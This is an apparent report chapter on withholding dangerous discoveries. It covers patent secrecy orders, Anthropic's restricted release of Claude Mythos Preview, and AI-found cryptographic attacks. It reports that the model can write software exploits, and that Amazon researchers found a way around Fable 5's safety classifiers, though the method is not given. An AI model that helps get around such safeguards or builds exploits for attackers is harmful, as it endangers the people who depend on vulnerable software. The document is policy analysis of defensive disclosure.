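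The study began with patents from 1982 to 2000 whose secrecy orders the government had later lifted. It matched each of these secret improvements to non-secret ones by field and application year, then matched the original patents that the improvements built on by field, year, whether the owner was American, and number of citations before the order. The Patent Office kept all applications confidential until it granted them, which typically took about two years, so the main analysis covers only secrecy orders that lasted at least three years. This left 505 originals with a secret improvement and 1,244 without.

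During the secrecy period, the original patents with a secret improvement received 1.35 fewer citations each, or 41% of the average. The loss continued after the secret patent was published, reaching 2.48 citations, or 45%, five years later. A statistical method designed for counts gave smaller losses of 29% and 33%. These figures are probably safer because a few heavily cited patents can distort an average.

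Orders that lasted less than a year made no detectable difference, as expected. The researchers also counted patents with similar wording instead of citations, and found about a quarter fewer. Citations also fell among companies with no defense contracts and in fields that had received no orders, which suggests the drop was not only due to defense companies applying for fewer patents to avoid orders. The study can't cover inventions that are still secret, which may well be the most dangerous ones.

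Secrecy orders also did less to slow people nearby than people farther away. The researchers found no clear loss of citations from patent owners within 500 kilometres of the original patent's owner, but a substantial loss beyond that distance. People working near one another may share knowledge in person, or may be working on the same problems.

These results show that secrecy reduces later invention but doesn't stop it. Even on the higher estimate of the reduction, people still produced more than half the usual number of inventions from the same starting points.

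### What happened when patents came out sooner

The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 did roughly the opposite of a secrecy order by requiring the Patent Office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. This brought publication forward by about two years on average. Twenty-six Nobel laureates opposed the change, arguing that early disclosure would discourage invention.

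Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu studied the law by comparing American patent applications with applications for the same inventions in Europe, where the patent office already published after 18 months. They described the study in a column for CEPR, a network of economists. After the law took effect, the American patents received nearly 15% more citations over ten years than their European counterparts, and the first citation came 25% sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that inventors were wasting less effort on ideas that others had already had. The large companies that the law affected most also spent more on research.

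The effect is in the same direction as in both studies of secrecy orders. It looks smaller, but inventors in Europe could already publish the same information, so 15% probably underestimates the value of disclosure. The law also let inventors keep their patent rights and talk about their inventions. A secrecy order takes away both, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues could not tell how much of the loss came from the unpublished document and how much from the inventor's silence.

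### More than 6,000 orders in force

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. In the previous 12 months the government had imposed 356 new orders and lifted 40, compared with only 45 new orders in a year four years earlier. Orders are still rare by wartime standards. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) put the number of new orders at about 50 out of 600,000 applications a year, which fits 2020 but is much too low for 2024.

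Modern orders vary in strictness. Of the 356 new orders, 145 were of the mildest type, which restricts exports but lets the inventor discuss the invention for legitimate business purposes. The strictest require secure storage and total silence. Orders can also apply to private inventors who have never taken government money, as 43 of the 85 new orders did in 2018. The Federation of American Scientists called such orders constitutionally suspect because they stop private citizens from speaking. Inventors can receive compensation, but it can be slow and modest. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy* lists two inventors who sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 in 2015.

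Secrecy orders are renewed annually, but they haven't always been reviewed each year. According to a U.S. Congress report, a temporary clause written for the Korean War emergency lasted 27 years and let orders continue without reconsideration until March 1979.

### What carries over to AI

Wartime secrecy had advantages that an AI lab would lack. Patent applications fell by almost half between the start of the war and 1943, as the country moved its engineers to military work, so there were fewer people who might rediscover a secret invention. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of the same theorem four hours apart. American secrecy orders also do not stop independent work abroad, such as Moonshot's in China.

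Ideas also travelled more slowly in the 1940s, when an engineer might learn what competitors had invented by reading printed patents in the company's technical library. AI researchers post results online and can read one another's work the same day. Many live in the same few cities and move between the same few companies. If the finding about distance applies to them, secrecy would be weakest among the people best able to use a capability discovery.

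The government could threaten prison, while a private lab can only dismiss people or sue them. But even the government's power depended on inventors wanting patents, because they then sent full descriptions of their work to the patent office, which could order it kept secret. A lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret never applies for a patent, and one that posts the method online has disclosed it before any official can object. A secrecy law for AI would need some other way to find out what labs had discovered.

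The estimates of lost follow-on work are more useful, but they need a different interpretation for AI. Economists treat lost inventions as harmful, whereas a lab that withholds a cheap way to train more capable models is trying to prevent follow-on work. But secrecy also prevents protective work, and nothing in either study suggests that it affects the two differently. In the opening section's example, withholding was worth +18 over twelve months, assuming it stopped all related work. If it stops only a third, as the lower estimates suggest, both *h* and *b* shrink to a third and the value falls to 12 × 2/3 − 6 = +2. The comparison is rough, because patents are not training methods, but a lab would be unwise to assume that its own secrecy would stop much more work than a federal law did.

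The effect on small firms suggests another risk for AI safety research. If a government began sealing safety results, large companies could still use their findings internally and move staff to other projects, but a small nonprofit with one research programme might have to abandon its subject, even if that subject most needed study.

### A secret with an end date

The wartime orders lasted up to five years, and most inventions became public soon after the war. A few took much longer, including two of the cryptographic applications, which the Patent Office did not grant until 2000. The later orders that de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied lasted four years on average. These periods are much longer than an AI lab could expect to keep a discovery secret, and the state had to threaten prison to achieve them.

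There is little sign that the public or ordinary competitors obtained the secret inventions early, though trusted suppliers received some of them with permission. Nobody has measured how much foreign intelligence services obtained, even though Congress intended the orders to guard against them.

It is also uncertain how much the orders harmed protective work, since neither study separates protective inventions from others. The armed forces could use what inventors offered them, so the orders probably did less harm to defense than to civilian industry. When a safety lab withholds a finding, no comparable group can use it unless the lab shares it with other safety teams or the government.

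The orders changed what some of their recipients worked on, apparently for more than a decade. In 2012 the Patent Office asked whether to widen the orders' purpose and also keep inventions secret to protect the country's "economic security", meaning the profits of American companies. Business groups objected that this would discourage research and deprive inventors of technical information, and Congress never adopted the idea. But it shows how easily a power to keep weapons from an enemy could come to be used against commercial competitors.

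## Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it to find and repair software flaws, because the model was so good at attacking software. Within three months OpenAI had released a model that came close to matching it, Anthropic had released a successor to the public, and the US government had forced that successor offline for almost three weeks.

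### How Anthropic found the ability

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. Earlier models could find flaws but could rarely exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws that Mozilla had since fixed in its Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

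The team also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model caused on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 got as far as the third step once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, which means complete control of the program, on ten targets.

Most of Anthropic's existing tests had become too easy, so the researchers tested Mythos Preview on real software. It found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Nobody had known about these flaws, so the model could not have memorised them. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

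Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. An open release would therefore have helped people with very little skill, as well as the fairly skilled attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most worried about the model's ability to assemble complete attacks from the flaws it found.

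According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do any of this. They attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. The discovery was incidental but not much of an accident, because Anthropic wanted a better programmer and was already testing each new model's hacking skill. A company probably can't make a model better at programming without also making it somewhat better at hacking, since both depend on understanding what a program will do.

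Anthropic disclosed the model's ability and published test results and a 244-page report, but it restricted access to the model so that the public could not use it. It told the maintainers of each program about that program's flaws and kept the details from everyone else until a fix was available. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic offered much stronger evidence than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

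By announcing the ability, Anthropic also showed every rival that it was achievable. This probably did little harm, since rivals were already close. Software companies also needed to know about the danger to prepare for it.

### Who received access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners for the restricted release. They were the cloud-computing businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

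The partners could scan their own software and open-source programs, and they agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it aimed to eventually release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous requests.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic would not name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not judge the selection.

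Choosing the largest suppliers makes sense, because one repair by Microsoft or Apple protects everyone who installs it. But an organisation with old equipment and no security staff may never install it. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were especially exposed. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) argued that skilled attackers used to ignore many such targets because they were not worth the effort, and that automation would change this. A programme with 200 members can help these operators only indirectly. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need the most advanced tools.

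### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of that date reported that Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

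Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its figures for serious flaws show where the work slowed down.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | about 530 |
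| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking, because maintainers had asked for them directly. If the unchecked flaws were confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones, Anthropic expected a total of nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

Anthropic had been scanning for a few months. If it had been scanning for three, maintainers were patching about 25 serious flaws a month, and patching 3,900 at that rate would take 13 years. The pace probably rose afterward, since many of the reports were recent and maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw. Anthropic also thought it had missed some unannounced patches. But even at ten times the pace, the repairs would take more than a year. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down.

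Companies repaired their own code much faster. Customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a different Anthropic product, based on a model already on general sale. Restricted access seems to help most when the organisation that receives the model also controls the software and employs people to fix it. For open-source projects, an extra programmer may have helped more than access to a better model.

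Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched so few flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws. For some of them, Carlini and colleagues published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the document when the hash was published. But outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the flaw is serious, or whether the thousands of other flaws exist. For those, they had to rely on Anthropic and the six security firms that helped it check them.

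### A jump in one skill

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

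Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a useful comparison because its maintainers had already scanned its code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch concluded that the model's main advantages in this kind of work were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered. Both are valuable when people's time is the main constraint. Schneier went further and rejected the claim that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding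 flaws.

On June 2, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as part of a long-term trend, and Meserole told Congress the same on June 4. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. AI systems had also been finding previously unknown flaws in real software since 2024.

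Meserole and Epoch can both be right, because Meserole's evidence concerns ordinary programming and finding flaws, while the jump Epoch measured was mostly in exploiting them. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, took a similar middle position in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calling the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Meserole's organisation represents Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, who might prefer lawmakers to see their products as predictable, but the forecasts Meserole cited were real and fairly accurate.

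### How long the lead lasted

Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend also gives a rough forecast of the holding time. If other developers stayed on the trend, they would match Mythos Preview in about November 2026, with a confidence interval of July 2026 to May 2027.

OpenAI got close much sooner. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, the AI Security Institute reported that a version of GPT-5.5 had completed one of the institute's simulated attacks on a computer network. Epoch AI explained that GPT-5.5 was about as good as an early version of Mythos Preview, but clearly worse than the version Anthropic gave its partners. Many people missed the difference because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests. OpenAI can hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement three weeks earlier, so it rediscovered most of the ability independently. OpenAI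 also ran a programme that gave vetted security workers extra access, so a second lab's success did not make the full ability available to attackers.

Anthropic ended part of its restriction on 9 June, after nine weeks, by releasing a newer model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

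A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. The company had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, so it may have finished them that week. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way around them. Still, outsiders could not tell how much the safeguards had improved that week and how much Anthropic's standard for "robust enough" had changed.

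Open-weight models were further behind. In October Epoch AI estimated that they lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model of similar ability by October or early November. The date could be later, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead when it appeared. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

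A rival can also catch up sooner by *distillation*, which means training its own model on another model's answers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities. Distillation is much harder when only 200 vetted organisations can use the model, so restricting access has a benefit besides allowing time for patches. The same newsletter reported that 360, a Chinese security company, had announced a tool it said was equal to Mythos, but this is weak evidence that 360 had caught up, because it sells security tools.

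### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He described the weakness as grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive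 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and that other public models could do the same things.

Anthropic later tested that claim, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If this is right, the order kept people from a model that, at least by this route, gave them no help in cybersecurity beyond what they could get from models that stayed available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with access to those models and Amazon's report could repeat the test.

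Commerce let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and quick warnings about serious misuse. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming work.

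For at least two weeks, the order also denied Mythos 5 to the defenders who were using it to look for flaws. It did not cover Mythos Preview, but it gave security teams abroad reason to wonder whether an American model would still be available the following week. They would have been wise to keep a second model ready.

### Why publishing can be legally safer than sharing

This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The controls come from the Export Administration Regulations. BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge, defines an export to include both sending a controlled item abroad and releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. Commerce can also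 write to a single company and require a licence immediately, without first consulting the public, as it did with Anthropic.

It isn't clear that the law allowed Commerce's order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable 5's users never receive its weights or source code, only answers to their questions. In 2016, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce also relied on a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, yet applied the order to foreigners from every country.

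The government could reply that distillation lets a user extract the technology from the model's answers. The *Review* compares this to *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Rozenshtein thought the government's general authority was plausible, but doubted that it extended to remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law did so. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

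eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes published information from US export controls. It applies to unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on freely, and posting something on an open website is enough. The exclusion doesn't cover some encryption software or files that let a machine make a gun. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) also excludes the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish.

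| What a foreign national receives | Position under the export rules |
|---|---|
| A method or model that anyone can download | Generally outside the rules |
| Controlled technology, such as a method or model weights, in private | An export, even inside the United States |
| Answers from a model on the lab's own servers | Disputed, though Commerce demanded a licence in June 2026 |

The exclusion protects free speech and is also practical. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. But this gives labs a perverse incentive to publish their weights. The government can order a lab to turn off a model that it keeps on its own servers and offers only to vetted users. Once the lab posts the weights for anyone to download, it can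 never take them back, yet it is generally beyond the reach of such an order. The consultancy inno3 recommended open models to European organisations partly for this reason.

The incentive also applies to methods. Soares and others suggested sharing risky interpretability results within a trusted circle of researchers. Suppose an American lab shares a training method with six such teams, two of which employ foreigners. Most AI research probably needs no export licence, but if Commerce decided to control the method, the lab would need permission to keep sharing it privately, unless it had already posted the method online. Export law therefore restricts limited sharing more than secrecy or publication, even though limited sharing may be the safest option for some discoveries.

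Anthropic is unlikely to publish its best model's weights to escape regulation, because it makes its money by selling access. The incentive to publish is stronger for a nonprofit, or for a method that nobody was planning to sell. The government could add an exception for dangerous AI models, as it has for guns and encryption. That would remove the incentive, but it would not retrieve anything already on the internet or bind a Chinese company such as Moonshot.

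### More delays

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed its order, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners at first. The request was reportedly about cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The government had intervened with Anthropic after the company chose its first users itself, but it made its request to OpenAI before the release, which at least avoided cutting off customers who already depended on the model.

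The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary in name only. Without a published framework, a lab with a new discovery can't work out in advance which results will lead to a restriction, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the government treats competitors alike. Unequal treatment was already a concern in June, when the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

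OpenAI delayed another model in August because of its cyber ability. By November the worries had spread beyond hacking, and the employees Mills interviewed at both companies doubted that some of the newer, unreleased models were safe enough to release. Project Glasswing helps less with that kind of doubt. A company can give defenders a model that is expert at hacking and let them patch their software, but if the worry is that people can't control the model, 200 trusted users may have the same trouble controlling it as everyone else.

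### A head start for defenders

How long Anthropic contained the ability depends on what counts as having it. OpenAI had most of it within weeks, and the public could use a safeguarded model of the same class after nine weeks. An unrestricted model that anyone could download was probably at least six months away. That last milestone matters most for security, because an attacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Six months is short compared with five years for a wartime secrecy order. It was long enough for Mozilla to repair Firefox many times over, but probably too short for the volunteers.

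The ability still spread, mainly to other AI developers who built their own models. No contract with Glasswing's members could have prevented that. Restricting access did more to keep the ability from people with little skill or money, who needed someone else to build the model first.

The rule did little harm to protective work compared with complete secrecy, because it gave defenders access. Those it excluded, such as small utilities and independent researchers, had to wait or use older models. Judging by Epoch's review, relying on older models hampered them less in finding flaws than in proving those flaws were dangerous. Commerce's order was worse for defenders in one respect, because it sorted people by nationality rather than by intent.

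It is too early to say whether the restriction changed Anthropic's purpose. The company gave up nine weeks of public sales and offered a great deal of free computing, which a business would not normally do with its best product. But it also gained close relationships with many of the world's largest companies and a set of security products to sell them. In October Anthropic turned what had been an emergency measure for one model into a regular way of supplying customers. It moved the members into one level of a three-level programme to which security professionals can apply, and said it would include new models as they appeared.

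## Code-breaking discoveries in 2026: one published, one proved but hidden, one withheld

Claude Mythos Preview mostly found programming mistakes, but in 2026 researchers also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, which programmers cannot correct. Google announced one in March but tried to hide the method. Anthropic published two attacks in July with full details. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use and would keep their methods secret.

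### Why nobody can patch a mathematical weakness

A *cipher* scrambles a message using a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The sender and receiver share one key in AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind. Strangers on the internet don't yet share a key, so they agree on one using *public-key cryptography*. Each person keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. It is easy to calculate the public key from the private key, but extremely hard to do the reverse.

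A *digital signature* uses the same kind of key pair to prove who sent something. The owner combines the private key with a document to produce a number, and anyone can check that number with the public key. Browsers check signatures to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website, and Bitcoin's software checks them before accepting a payment.

Many of these systems use *elliptic curves*. Everyone starts from the same public point on a curve, and the private key is the number of times to add that point to itself. The resulting point is the public key. Anyone who knows the private key can compute the public key in a few hundred steps. For the common 256-bit curves, the best published way to find the private key from the public key on an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which is far too many to carry out. An older system, RSA, relies instead on the difficulty of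 factoring large numbers.

If one program carries out these steps wrongly, a programmer can fix it without breaking its connections to other programs. But if somebody finds a shortcut back to the private key, every correct program is vulnerable. Both ends of each connection then have to switch to different mathematics, and no update can protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. The problem is closer to the master keys that Shevlane and Dafoe discussed than to an ordinary software flaw.

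Replacements for RSA and elliptic curves already exist. Researchers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break both. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore held a public competition for *post-quantum* methods, which should resist such a machine. Its main choices use *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Organisations had started to switch before 2026, but most thought they had years to finish.

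### Google proves that it has a secret

In March 2026, Google announced that quantum computers might be able to break common encryption by the end of the decade. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs* describes a quantum algorithm that could break one form of elliptic-curve cryptography with 1,175 logical qubits, which are reliable units of quantum memory. Experts had thought it would take at least 20 times as many. The largest quantum computer in July 2026 had just under 100, so nobody could run the algorithm yet.

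Google's researchers worried that other people would misuse the algorithm or quickly improve it, so they kept it secret and published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that someone has a result without revealing it. Computer scientists invented the idea in the mid-1980s, but according to Bischoff nobody had used it to announce a scientific discovery before.

Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours, though they look identical to your friend. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether the balls were swapped. If they were identical, you would guess right half the time, so your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Your friend ends up convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red. Google's proof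 used software instead of a friend, and the hidden information was the algorithm.

A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan showed that the first version had a serious flaw and would accept false claims. They used it to "prove" that a quantum computer could break the encryption without any Toffoli gates, a basic kind of logical operation. An algorithm without these gates could not do the necessary logic, and Google's used more than two million. Google corrected the flaw in mid-April.

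The flaw meant that the proof gave no reason to believe Google's claim, though the claim could still be true. Outsiders were able to find the flaw because Google had published the proof, so this kind of secrecy allows some checking. But they could not look for errors in the algorithm itself or build on it.

Bischoff reports that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. The announcement would have helped anyone trying to find it. The proof hid the method but disclosed how big a machine it needed, so researchers working on the same problem learned that a much smaller algorithm was possible and roughly how small.

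In the earlier formula, a *T* of a few days makes the first term almost zero, which left Google with the downside of secrecy, *c*. Google had little to gain from secrecy anyway, because attackers had no machine that could run the algorithm. The useful part of the announcement was the warning to switch sooner, which Google could have given while also publishing the method. Google's researchers had also been looking for this result, so the discovery was not incidental.

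### Anthropic publishes two attacks

In late July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two pieces of cryptography. The first was HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of NIST's competition for additional post-quantum signatures. The model found an unexpected symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but they had not shown whether anyone could find one.

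The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have to double the size of its keys to restore the original security. That would remove much of its appeal, because efficiency was its main selling point.

The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Its supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. Anthropic ran several copies of the model at once, and two of them worked on the crucial idea. One dropped it too early, but the other made it work.

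The second attack was on a weakened version of AES. With its shortest keys, the full cipher scrambles each message in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. But an attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, or about 40 million trillion trillion, so the attack is purely theoretical.

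At first the model kept reporting that AES had no weaknesses left to find. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and later repeated the advice several times. It found the main idea after working for about three days on the seven-round version of AES. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. A lab that wants to withhold such a result has a problem, because it may have to rely on a few employees to check something that outside specialists would understand much better.

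Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June. It also asked academics to confirm the findings and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. In July it notified NIST's public mailing list about HAWK when it released the results publicly. This was an easy case of coordinated disclosure because nobody was using HAWK and the attack on AES did not threaten the full cipher, so Anthropic did not have to wait for anyone to replace anything.

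Cryptographers who discussed the results online were more impressed by the HAWK attack than by the AES result, which they considered a modest improvement on work from 2013. Anyone could run the attack's code and watch it recover a key from HAWK's smallest version, and the attack had probably ended HAWK's chance of becoming a standard. It used familiar tools, but applied them more thoroughly than people had. Ellen Boehm of Keyfactor, a company that manages digital certificates, said in CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* that the research showed NIST's evaluation process was working.

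Anthropic also revealed that $100,000 and a general-purpose model could produce expert-level code-breaking, which is more generally useful information. It published the model's reasoning from the AES discovery and helped three universities build CryptanalysisBench, a test of this ability. Rivals could learn from both how to get similar results from their own models. I think publication was still right on balance, because cryptographers needed to know that their competition entries would soon face this kind of attack.

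Anthropic ended its July report by asking what researchers should do if a model broke cryptography that people were using. According to press reports, it had to answer that question by October.

### A rumour in November

Before the public learned of that discovery, a less dangerous one caused a scare. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, including the kind that NIST's new standards rely on. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) called it a huge development in theory but not an imminent danger. The attack would be impractically slow even on a good quantum computer.

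One of those cryptographers, Charles Hoskinson, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Anthropic had used the same technique for unpatched software flaws. Because a title is short and uses predictable words, Michael DeBono was able to use Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable to guess titles until one matched the hash. Adding a long string of random characters to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

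Meanwhile, a new panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had set up a website promising a statement. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. When Anthropic published the research on 30 November, the group concluded that the attack would take more computation than attacks already known against NIST's main standards.

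Knodel thought everybody should have waited patiently for the paper. Aaronson asked why Anthropic had not released it once the rumours started. I find Aaronson more persuasive in this case, because the attack posed no immediate threat and the details would have calmed people down. Knodel's advice is better for a finding that attackers could use.

### The government's warnings

Two days later, the US government announced that AI companies had privately told it about other discoveries, which did affect cryptography in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had found these weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected cryptography, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

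The first official notice, *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, was fairly reassuring. It came from the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). But the NSA, which both protects American government systems and breaks foreign codes, issued a more alarming notice the same day. Tsai (2026) quotes it alongside the reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The table also includes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose views come from Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, and NIST, whose statement Soghoian (2026) discusses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

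| Who, and when | How serious is the threat? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|
| Three US agencies, 2 December | Not "immediate and widespread" | Upgrade quickly |
| NSA alone, 2 December | "Significant" for systems that protect sensitive information | Speed up the switch immediately, especially for classified systems |
| NCSC, 3 December | "No immediate threat", though the discovery is new and valid | Meet the existing deadlines, including the end of 2030 for the most important systems |
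| NIST, 3 December | No rating of the private findings, but confidence in its post-quantum standards | Speed up aggressively and expect earlier deadlines |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not an immediate threat to the public | Follow the NSA's advice |

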